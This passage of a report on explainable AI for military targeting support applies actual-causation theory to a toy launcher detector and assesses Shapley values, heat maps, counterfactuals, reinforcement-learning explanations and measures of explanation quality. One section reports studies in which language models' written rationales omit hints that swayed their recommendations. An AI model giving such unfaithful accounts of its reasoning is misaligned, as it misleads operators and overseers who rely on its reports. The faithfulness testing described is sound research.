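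Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified version because it avoids known problems with backup causes and is easier to compute.

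The definition works on a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a *context* u fixes these values. The equations then determine all the other variables, which form the set V. The candidate cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several, and φ stands for the output. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in this model and context. Square brackets mean that someone has overridden the equations and set a variable by hand, and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if it meets three conditions:

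- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. In words, the candidate cause and the output both really occurred.
- AC2: there are a set W of other variables in V, whose actual values are w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if X had been different, and the variables in W had kept the values they really had, the output would not have occurred. W can be empty.
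- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. In words, the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, as Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping it and sneezing.

AC2 solves the problem of the bottle by letting us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock still had not hit, the bottle would be whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would still break without it, whichever true facts we hold fixed. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize a cause as a but-for cause, given something that is true.

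### The parked vehicle

A real detector has far too many inputs to work through by hand, so suppose that the system instead follows a rule with three yes-or-no inputs:

flag = (S and H) or L

S is 1 if the vehicle's shape matches a launcher's, H is 1 if its engine is hot, and L is 1 if it is near a known launch site. The system flags a vehicle if it has both a launcher's shape and a hot engine, or if it is near a known launch site. The table shows what happens to the flag when one or more inputs flip.

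| Inputs switched | Engine cold (S=1, H=0, L=1) | Engine hot (S=1, H=1, L=1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flag | Flag |
| S | Flag | Flag |
| H | Flag | Flag |
| L | No flag | Flag |
| S and H | Flag | Flag |
| S and L | No flag | No flag |
| H and L | Flag | No flag |
| S, H and L | No flag | No flag |

The inputs do not influence one another here, so holding some at their actual values makes no difference beyond what the table shows.

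When the engine is cold, switching location (L) alone removes the flag, so L = 1 is a cause. Switching shape (S) alone leaves the flag in place, so shape fails AC2. Switching both removes the flag, but switching L is enough, so the pair fails AC3, which leaves location as the only cause.

The vehicle's shape is therefore not a reason for this flag, and "because of its shape" is a false answer. The answer is tempting because it correctly describes the input, probably correlates with flags (the rule uses shape in other cases), and would reasonably justify believing that the vehicle is a launcher.

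Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C does. Only C's act is a cause of death. The 2001 definition also counted A's loading as a cause, because under it one could suppose that B had fired and C had not. It would likewise have made "because of its shape" true for the parked vehicle, because one could suppose a hot engine and no launch site. The modified definition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

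When the engine is hot, no single factor passes the but-for test, because the vehicle would still have been flagged if any one of the shape match, the heat or the location had been absent. Testing one factor at a time would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that nothing caused the flag. The modified definition allows joint causes, and the table contains two: {S, L} and {H, L}. Switching both factors in either pair removes the flag, while switching only one does not. The pair {S, H} is not a cause because the location keeps the flag in place. Each of the three factors is therefore part of a cause.

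Few operators would know what to do with "{S, L} and {H, L}", but there is a more natural way to say it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) defines an explanation of a neural network's output as a smallest set of inputs that is enough to produce it when all the others are neutral. With the hot engine there are two such sets, {L} and {S, H}, so the screen could read: "Near a known launch site. Also has the shape and heat of a launcher. Either would have been enough." This tells her that the flag would still appear if the list of launch sites were wrong, whereas with a cold engine it would not.

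Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also measure how responsible each factor is for the output. A factor's score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before the output depends on that factor. With the cold engine, location scores 1 and shape scores 0. With the hot engine, all three factors score ½. These scores are correct, but they don't show, as the sentence on the screen does, that location was sufficient by itself while shape and heat were sufficient only together.

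The result also depends on how much of the program the model describes. Suppose the software checks the list of launch sites first, and examines shape and heat only if the location does not match. In the hot-engine case the location matches, so the software never runs the second check. If the causal model includes a variable for "the shape-and-heat check succeeded", that variable is 0. Holding it at 0 and switching off the location match removes the flag, so location alone becomes the cause, much like Suzy's throw. Halpern shows the same effect for a forest fire and regards it as a strength, since including a mechanism in the model suggests that somebody cares about it.

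Both versions of the program give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell them apart without looking inside. According to *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026), one can find actual causes for a classifier without knowing its internals, but these are causes among the inputs. Such causes are probably more useful to the operator, because she needs to know whether the program would still raise the flag if the location were wrong. An investigator who wants to know which check produced the flag needs the code or the logs.

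Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove that his definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Three binary inputs have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, and an image has many more inputs than that. Methods that generate explanations for real detectors therefore have to approximate the definition.

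### Objections to the standard

The standard requires an explanation to give true causes, but not all of them. A complete causal account would include the list of sites behind the location match, the analysts who compiled it and the satellites that took the pictures, which is far too much for an operator with a few minutes. AC3 removes superfluous causes, a foil removes those that both labels share, and the explanation can also omit what the operator already knows. In an example that Halpern and Pass borrow from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson's years of work in asbestos manufacturing do not explain his lung cancer to someone who already knew about them.

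Shortening the rest is difficult. Madumal and colleagues propose "minimally complete" explanations, which keep the first and last links in a causal chain and omit those in between. They developed the idea for a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, where it seems sensible. In targeting, a similar rule could remove the wrong link. If the chain runs from the vehicle's coordinates through the list of launch sites to the flag, the rule would omit the list entry, even if it was out of date.

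When an explanation has to leave out some causes, it would be safer to keep the abnormal ones. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argues that structural equations alone do not capture people's judgements about causes, and adds a theory of what is normal. The answer should therefore mention a ten-year-old entry in a list that analysts are supposed to review every month, but not a camera that worked as usual.

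A short and true answer may not always exist. Miller, following Lipton, expects the difference between a fact and its foil to be small because people usually ask about close alternatives. That is plausible for the difference between a crow and a magpie, but in a neural network the difference between "launcher" and "crane truck" could be spread over thousands of tiny contributions. Telling the operator that no short answer covers most of them would then be more helpful than describing only the largest.

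The right contrast depends on who is asking, and another objection is that this rules out a standard answer. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, which explains why she didn't leave it closed but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. He concedes that people often leave the foil unstated and that it may be hard or impossible to find out. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) lists many things that prompt people to want an explanation, from surprise at an output to worry about what to do if the system gets it wrong.

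However, the asker determines only which causes are worth mentioning, not what the causes are. Once she has chosen "crane truck" as the foil, what separated the two labels is a matter of fact. A system can use the label with the second-highest score as the default foil and let her pick another. If she picks one that isn't on its list, such as "decoy", the system should show that it could never have given that label, as Miller recommends for impossible foils. This would be especially valuable here, because it means that nothing has yet ruled out a decoy.

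Some people who ask "why" have no foil in mind. Miller cites the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who believe that some "why" questions are requests for an unbroken causal chain rather than a contrast. After a strike, investigators often want such a chain, and they have time to read it.

The most serious objection is that a true cause may be a bad reason. The rule flags every vehicle near a known launch site, including crane trucks and bread vans. The explanation "because of its location" fully meets the causal-reasons standard but gives very little support for a strike. Mueller and colleagues describe a related problem that the computer scientist Ed Felten calls unreasonableness, where an algorithm uses information that seems rationally justifiable but makes unreasonable or unfair decisions.

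The standard is therefore necessary but not sufficient. As with the label that rested on a shadow, a bad reason helps the operator as long as she can see it, but she may not recognise it as bad. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* notes that some people accept explanations despite flaws or gaps in the reasoning, so the answer should keep the question about the vehicle visibly separate, with its own evidence. Some critics add that people cannot reliably explain their own decisions either, but this affects whether to hold machines to the standard, not what an answer should contain.

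### What an adequate answer supplies

For the parked vehicle with the cold engine, an adequate answer would give the operator:

- the cause of the flag and the alternative it excludes: the system flagged the vehicle, instead of ignoring it, because it is near a known launch site;
- what would have changed the output: without the location match there would have been no flag, and no other set of factors would have been enough;
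- any factor she might wrongly credit: the shape matched but made no difference, because the engine was cold;
- the source and date of whatever caused the flag: which report put the site on the list, and when;
- a way to challenge the answer, by changing an input or choosing another foil;
- separately, the evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, including how often flags with this cause have turned out to be right.

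## Which techniques report causes, and which only appear to?

When the operator asks why the system flagged the parked vehicle, the software might give her a score for each input, a coloured image, a statement of what would have changed the result, or a written explanation. Any of these can appear to report the cause of the flag without doing so. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's description of a project with US Air Force funding, acknowledges that "current explanation techniques tend to be untrustworthy".

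A technique that changes an input, reruns the system and reports the result gives at least some direct evidence of what the output depends on, whereas one that only describes the input or fits another model that behaves similarly does not. But even a technique that reruns the system many times can summarise the results in a misleading way, as the most popular one does.

### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A software tool called SHAP estimates them for machine-learning models. The idea is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much each one shifts the expected output, and average over every possible order. For input i, the formula is:

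Sv(i) = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of inputs that does not contain i, and n is the number of inputs. v(A) is the average output when the inputs in A keep their actual values and the others vary. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in A come before i.

The parked-vehicle rule was flag = (S and H) or L, for shape, heat and location. Take the vehicle with the cold engine (S=1, H=0, L=1), and let all eight combinations of inputs be equally likely. With nothing fixed, five of the eight produce a flag, so v is 5/8. Fixing shape raises v to 3/4, fixing heat lowers it to 1/2, fixing both gives 1/2, and any set that includes location gives 1. The score for shape is therefore:

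Sv(S) = 1/3 (3/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 1) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 1/24

The same calculation gives −1/12 for heat and 5/12 for location. All the scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

Location correctly gets the highest score. But shape gets a positive score, although it made no difference to this flag, and heat gets a negative score twice as large, although the vehicle would still have been flagged if its engine had been hot. Shape's score of 1/24 comes from other vehicles, which have hot engines, but the operator is asking about this vehicle.

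The scores also depend on what the method compares the vehicle with:

| Engine | Comparison | Shape | Heat | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | All eight combinations, equally likely | 1/24 | −1/12 | 5/12 |
| Cold | A cold vehicle of another shape, away from any site | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold | A hot vehicle of another shape, away from any site | 1/3 | −1/6 | 5/6 |
| Hot | All eight combinations, equally likely | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

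The rule and the vehicle are the same in all the cold-engine rows, yet the score for shape ranges from zero to one third. When the engine is hot, the score for location falls by half. The operator could not tell from this that the vehicle would now still be flagged without the location match, or that shape and heat were sufficient only together.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such errors are across all 65,534 rules that take four yes-or-no inputs and don't always give the same output. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output. In 62% of the rules, an irrelevant input had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one case, and in one small decision tree an irrelevant input had the largest value. Their conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation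 seems too sweeping, because in their own counts an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in about 10% of individual cases and had the largest value in fewer than two in a thousand. However, an operator has no way of knowing which cases these are.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the actual and the average output, and that score inputs separately when the model treats them separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. If the model is as flexible as a typical neural network, someone who sees only these scores can't be sure of predicting better than chance how the output would respond to a change in one input. A zero score doesn't mean that the model didn't use the input, and a positive score doesn't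 mean that increasing the input would raise the output. The theorem is about worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding which question matters and then querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs.

Correlated inputs can also make importance rankings unreliable. Active launchers tend to have both the right shape and a hot engine, so a model can learn to rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with correlated inputs, no ranking of overall importance can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same when developers retrain it, and put every input in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order half the time. Averaging scores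 across 25 or more models and reporting interchangeable inputs as ties mostly solves this problem. But the average describes the models as a group, and may not describe the one that flagged the vehicle the operator is assessing.

Attribution is more useful to testers. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied eight neural networks that identify ten types of target in radar images. The study divided each image into target, radar shadow and background, and calculated a Shapley value for each region. The networks were 93% to 98% accurate on test images, but the background accounted for 27% to 50% of the Shapley values. The most accurate network relied on the background the most, with 50% for the background and only 27% for the target.

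The background contains no information about what a vehicle is, but it helped the networks classify vehicles because each type stood on slightly different ground. This was true in both the training and test images, so the test could not expose the problem. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast between targets and background, the background contributed less to the classifications, which confirmed that the networks had been exploiting this contrast. A tester would learn from this that the system may fail on other terrain. The method worked well here because there were only three regions, the comparison was explicit, and the question was about the networks' general behaviour rather than a single flag.

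### Heat maps

Heat maps apply feature attribution to the pixels of an image. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the label's score. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner maps.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. In one check, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that explains the trained network should look very different in both checks. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly did.

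Integrated Gradients fell in between, because its maps still looked like the object after the weights were scrambled but lost the original pattern of positive and negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some heat maps. An operator who sees the outline of a launcher highlighted on her screen may be seeing only the vehicle's edges.

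*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified check. A method that fails the original check may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

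Viewers still have to interpret a heat map, even when it is accurate. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested a well-known claim about an agent that plays Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The heat map lights up around a gap in the wall of bricks, so people inferred that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap by mirroring the bricks, the bright patch didn't follow it. They also collected 46 claims that researchers had based on heat maps of game-playing agents, and found that only three came with any further experimental evidence.

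They recommend treating a heat map as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by changing the game itself. Changing pixels is a weaker test, because blurring or greying out a patch produces an image that could never occur in the game, and the network may respond to that. Similarly, if painting the launch tubes out of a photograph lowers the score for "missile launcher", the cause may be either the missing tubes or the smear of paint. Photographs of the same vehicle with its tubes physically removed would be better evidence.

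### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual generator searches for a changed input that produces a different output. For the vehicle with the cold engine, it might report, "The system would not have flagged this vehicle if it had been away from the launch site." If the generator ran the system on the changed input, the statement is true, and it gives the operator something she can check.

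It may not be the only true statement, though. For the hot engine, the generator could report that the flag disappears if the location and heat both change, but omit that changing the location and shape also works. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a stricter method that lists every answer. An answer to "why" is a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, and an answer to "why not" is a smallest set whose change can alter it. In this example, the "why" sets are the sufficient sets from the previous section, {L} and {S, H}, and the "why not" sets are the actual causes found there, {S, L} and {H, L}. Every set on one list shares an input with every set on the other, so a program can derive either list from the other.

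Such lists are practical for small models but take a great deal of computation for large ones. Photographs are difficult for a different reason, which is that noise too faint for people to see can change a network's output, as Atrey and colleagues note. "The label would have been crane truck if these pixels had been slightly lighter" may be true, but the operator learns nothing about vehicles from it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes generators that use a second neural network to draw realistic alternatives. These alternatives are easier to understand, but they may differ from the original in several ways at once, and the viewer can't be sure which difference mattered.

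A model simple enough to read avoids most of this, since anyone can work out what it would do with another input, but someone still has to extract the cause. Suppose a decision tree tests shape, then heat, then location. For the vehicle with the cold engine, the route through the tree is "launcher's shape, engine cold, near a known site, therefore flag". Printing the whole route presents the shape as a reason, although it made no difference. The software should reduce the route to the location, which is easy with a tree this small.

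Developers sometimes keep a neural network that nobody can interpret and fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, to its behaviour. This is one of the approaches DARPA funded. The tree shows how it reaches its own labels, which may not be how the network reaches them. Suppose the two agree on 95 of 100 images. On the other five, the tree explains a label that the network didn't give. Even on the 95, both may label an image "launcher" when the tree relies on launch tubes and the network on a sharp shadow. To discover this, developers would have to change the tubes and the shadow separately and rerun the network.

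### Agents that act over time

Some decision-support systems recommend a series of actions, such as a convoy's route or a drone's search pattern. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, tries actions and learns from rewards. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. If an operator asks why the drone turned north, the reason may be what the turn makes possible ten moves later, which a score for each pixel can't express.

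Madumal and colleagues answer such questions with an *action influence graph*. In a simplified version of StarCraft II, where players build up a base and an army, it works as follows:

1. An expert draws a graph of the game. Arrows connect quantities that affect one another, and each arrow carries the action that produces the effect. Building supply depots, for example, makes a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings.
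2. While the agent trains, a regression on its recorded experience estimates the size of each effect.
3. To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from depots to the goals and reports the beginning and end of the chain.
4. To answer "Why not build a barracks?", the program estimates the conditions in which a barracks would have been the best choice and compares them with the actual ones. The agent had one depot, and in the imagined case it has three. The answer is that it wanted more depots, in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

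These answers are contrastive and easy to follow, but the graph models what actions do in the game and does not include the agent's policy. The agent might build a depot simply because it always does so at that point, in which case the explanation gives a good reason for the action but not its cause.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent picks whichever action has the biggest effect. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft and 57% for a simulated walking robot. The StarCraft figure makes the explanations more credible, although different reasons can lead to the same action. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy. It also adds chains in which one action enables a later one, because people who explained the agent's play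 in their own words mostly referred to a future action.

CAMEL, a project in DARPA's programme, models the agent's choices directly. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an approach that goes roughly like this:

1. The developers pick variables that a player would understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map or the health of the player's marines.
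2. They change one aspect of the game, hold everything else constant, and record what the agent does.
3. From many such experiments they fit a causal model that runs from the variables to the agent's actions.
4. To answer "why", the interface names the variables that drove the action. In one example, the agent attacked a location because of the number of enemies in the top half and the marines' health.
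5. To answer "why not", the program queries the causal model for changes that would have led to another action.

This method comes much closer to the causal-reasons standard, because its evidence is how the agent reacted when something changed. The team's first agent played the arcade game Amidar and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but the explanations made no sense. When the team removed enemies or moved the player, the agent's score collapsed, because it had only memorised good moves for familiar situations. For a military buyer, exposing this flaw is a success for the method, since an ordinary test had shown only that the agent played well.

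It is still hard to choose which changes to show, because many would have altered the action and Druce and colleagues had no reliable way to rank them. In an example they borrow from a philosopher, some flowers died that would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody blames the Queen. People make this judgement easily, but software needs some account of what is normal to make it.

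In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the foil, which is the action she expected. A model trained on recordings played in reverse then generates a picture of the situation that should have come before that action. For their agent, which makes coffee in a game, the picture might show an ingredient where the agent usually found it. A user who can't retrain the agent can use the picture to see what to change in the world instead. A tester should still put the agent in the pictured situation to check whether it takes the expected action.

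Work that builds on action influence graphs has since automated much of the drawing. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learned the graph without prior knowledge of its structure. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, did this much faster, and for games in which each side controls many units. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. For every pair of variables, a statistical model produces estimates of how one affects the next change in the other when the rest stay constant. The program draws an arrow between them if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero.

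One graph of a moment in the strategy game MicroRTS links more barracks to more long-range units, and more long-range units to fewer heavy enemy units. This explains why the agent would build a barracks in terms a player would use. A user can also ask what would happen with more heavy units. In a lighter version of the game, the method predicted the agent's actions correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary decision tree. It built its graph in half a second, while an older technique took 21 seconds. On a simple pole-balancing task, the decision tree did slightly better.

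Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour "rather than to recover the agent's internal reasoning". Their causal claims also rest on weaker evidence than CAMEL's, because the program learns from recorded games and not from experiments on the agent. If an important variable is missing, it can report a coincidence as a cause. Zhang and colleagues had to include the time elapsed, for example, because events at the same stage of a game would otherwise appear to cause one another. As of 2026, software can draw the causal arrows, but people still choose the variables, and graphs with hundreds of variables remain difficult to learn and display. For a military planner that runs in a simulator, it would make sense to use CausalXRL to generate the arrows and then test the important ones by intervening, as CAMEL did.

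### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can read the whole file on the parked vehicle, recommend a strike and write a fluent paragraph of reasons. It generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that they match what led to the recommendation.

Fluency makes an unfaithful explanation hard to notice. In the 2026 study *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 language-model responses to maritime and near-military prompts, such as whether to engage or withdraw from an approaching ship. On five-point scales, the responses scored well for plausibility and clear actions, but only 2.4 for making their assumptions, sources or reasoning visible. The raters agreed poorly with one another, so the exact figures mean little. They also judged how the text came across, and a response that looks well grounded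 can still be unfaithful.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. Suppose a tester adds a note to the file saying that the commander already believes the vehicle is a launcher. The model recommends a strike in 80 of 100 runs with the note and in 35 of 100 without it. The note must have changed the recommendation in at least 45 of the 80 runs, though nobody can tell which ones, because the model's output varies from run to run. If hardly any of the 80 rationales mention the note, many of them have left out a cause.

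Results from hint tests are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In one experiment, three such models were much more faithful than models that answer directly, but only one kind of hint was tested. In another, which used logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A high score on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model will be with another.

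It also matters which text the operator can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of twelve open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A person who read only the answer would have found out about the hint in about a third of cases. A system that shows operators the answer and discards the working would therefore lose most mentions of the hint. Testers and investigators, at least, should have the working.

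These experiments detect only influences that somebody thought to plant, and researchers disagree about what they imply. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the real reasoning happens in the model's internal states. It cites a paper with the opposite view, that a written chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may omit one cause and still be right about the others. In targeting, though, the omitted cause could be the one that matters. For example, if the explanation doesn't mention that a commander's opinion influenced the model's recommendation, the operator could mistake the recommendation for independent support for that opinion.

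Another test is to edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the steps are missing, the model probably didn't need them, whereas a planted mistake that carries through to the answer shows that the model was using that step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for "epiphenomenal" reasoning, its term for steps that appear in the text but don't influence the answer.

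Researchers can also intervene inside the model through *activation patching*. They run the model on the file with and without the commander's note, then copy some of the internal values from one run into the other. If values from the run with the note change "wait" to "strike" in the run without it, those values were enough to change the recommendation. If overwriting those values in the run with the note removes the "strike" recommendation, the recommendation depended on them. Even an honest rationale does not provide this kind of evidence. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) is part of a growing effort to check what models write against what they compute.

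Patching can miss a cause. In the example of the parked vehicle with the hot engine, removing one factor left the flag in place because another could produce it. A network may contain similar backups, so an intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that the values played no part. A patch can also create a combination of values that never occurs in normal use, like the painted-out photograph. Even when a patch shows that certain numbers mattered, it doesn't show what they represent. To call them "deference to the commander", researchers would have to show that they play that role across many other files. This work requires access to the model's internals, which a military that rents a commercial model may not have, and far more time than an operator has.

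### The techniques against the requirements

No technique in the table can supply the source and date of the data behind a flag, or how often flags with the same cause have been right. The source and date have to come from the database, and the rate of correct flags has to come from test records.

| Technique | Does it name a cause of the output? | Does it say what would have changed the output? | Does it rule out factors she might wrongly credit? | Can she challenge it? |
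|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Not reliably, since scores mix in other cases | No | No, and it may credit them | Only by changing the comparison |
| Heat maps | Only a hypothesis | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual search | Yes, if it reruns the system | Yes, but perhaps not every way | Only if the list is complete | Yes, by asking for another output |
| Readable model, reduced to smallest sets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
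| Readable imitation of another model | Only for the imitation | Only for the imitation | No | Yes, but the imitation answers |
| Action influence graph | It names effects of the action, not causes of the choice | Yes, according to the graph | No | Yes, by naming another action |
| CAMEL | Yes, where the fitted model matches the agent | Yes, but ranking the changes is unsolved | Partly | Yes, by asking about other conditions |
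| CausalXRL | Yes for behaviour, if no important variable is missing | Yes, as an estimate | Partly | Yes, by asking "what if" |
| Language model's rationale | Unknown without tests | It may, but the claim needs testing | No | Yes, but the reply needs testing too |
| Activation patching | Yes, inside the model | Yes, for the inputs compared | Yes, if testers look for them | No, it is a tool for testers |

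## Which measures of explanations exist, and why can none be used off the shelf?

Even a technique that reports the true cause of a flag helps the operator only if she understands the report and decides better because of it. DARPA's programme funded a set of measures to check this. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes six: the goodness of the explanation, the user's satisfaction, the quality of her mental model, her curiosity, her trust, and the joint performance of user and system.

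In a simple model that connects these measures, good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental models, and better mental models lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Hoffman and colleagues call the model deficient as psychology and want researchers to test its links, several of which look weak. Unless every link holds, a unit can't safely infer the effect of explanations on its missions from a two-minute satisfaction questionnaire.

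### Goodness and satisfaction

To measure *goodness*, researchers who did not build the system read an explanation without using it in a task and answer yes or no to seven statements. For the launcher detector, one statement would be "The explanation of how the detector works is sufficiently complete." The checklist takes minutes and needs no operators, so it is an easy way to weed out vague explanations. But none of the statements is about whether the explanation is true. A detailed account of how the detector recognises launch tubes could do well even if the network relies on shadows.

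Faithfulness therefore needs its own test. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) recommends doing it before any study with users. The report records a seminar on how to evaluate explanations, which about twenty researchers held in spring 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

*Satisfaction* is the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. After using the system, they rate seven statements from 1 to 5, much like those on the goodness checklist. An operator might rate "This explanation of how the detector works is useful to my goals." Her ratings can show that the explanation is too long or leaves out something she needs, but not whether she has understood it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

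The evidence behind the scale is thin. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly researchers and computer scientists, judged which statements belonged on the scale. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. Answers to different statements also agreed well with one another, but this consistency doesn't show that the scale measures what it is meant to.

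The bad explanations in this test were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test did not include an explanation that was detailed, relevant and false, which would be more dangerous to an operator.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that many papers on explanation methods involved no users, and that many others relied heavily on subjective measures of satisfaction, trust and confidence. This makes it hard to compare methods across studies. The paper also cites a suggestion that satisfaction ratings mean more when they come from experts, which would favour asking experienced analysts over recruits.

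### Mental models

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they elicit it through tasks. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven such tasks. Users may think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, or look for mistakes planted in an explanation. An interviewer could also ask the operator, "Can you imagine situations in which the detector would flag the wrong vehicle?" An operator who understood the rule for the parked vehicle would mention any truck near a known launch site.

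To score her answers, researchers break them into simple statements and compare these with an expert's. Suppose the expert lists four facts about the rule: a location match is enough by itself, shape and heat together are enough, neither shape nor heat is enough alone, and the list of sites comes from analysts' reports. The operator correctly says that location is enough by itself, but wrongly says that visible launch tubes are enough. Half of what she said is correct, and she covered a quarter of the expert's list. Researchers need the first figure to detect false beliefs and the second to detect gaps. If she had mentioned only the location, she would have scored 100% on the first but still 25% on the second.

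This is far more informative than a satisfaction rating, but transcribing and coding interviews takes a long time. Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 representative participants can be enough. If the quality of their mental models matches their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

That assumption is doubtful. Hoffman and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore advise using more than one task. Explaining a system to someone else is also a good way to learn about it, so an operator who has been through a long interview may understand the detector better than colleagues who have not. In that case, her later results won't represent theirs.

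### Predicting the system's next output

A prediction task is quicker. Users see a new case and predict what the system will do with it, preferably also saying how confident they are and why. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish the *observed* understanding that such tasks measure from *self-reported* understanding. They recommend collecting both, because users who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much.

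The choice of cases can easily distort the result. Suppose the detector labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. An operator who is good at recognising vehicles could predict the true label every time and match the detector's output in those 80 cases without knowing anything about it. Her predictions for the other 20 are a much better test of whether she understands the detector.

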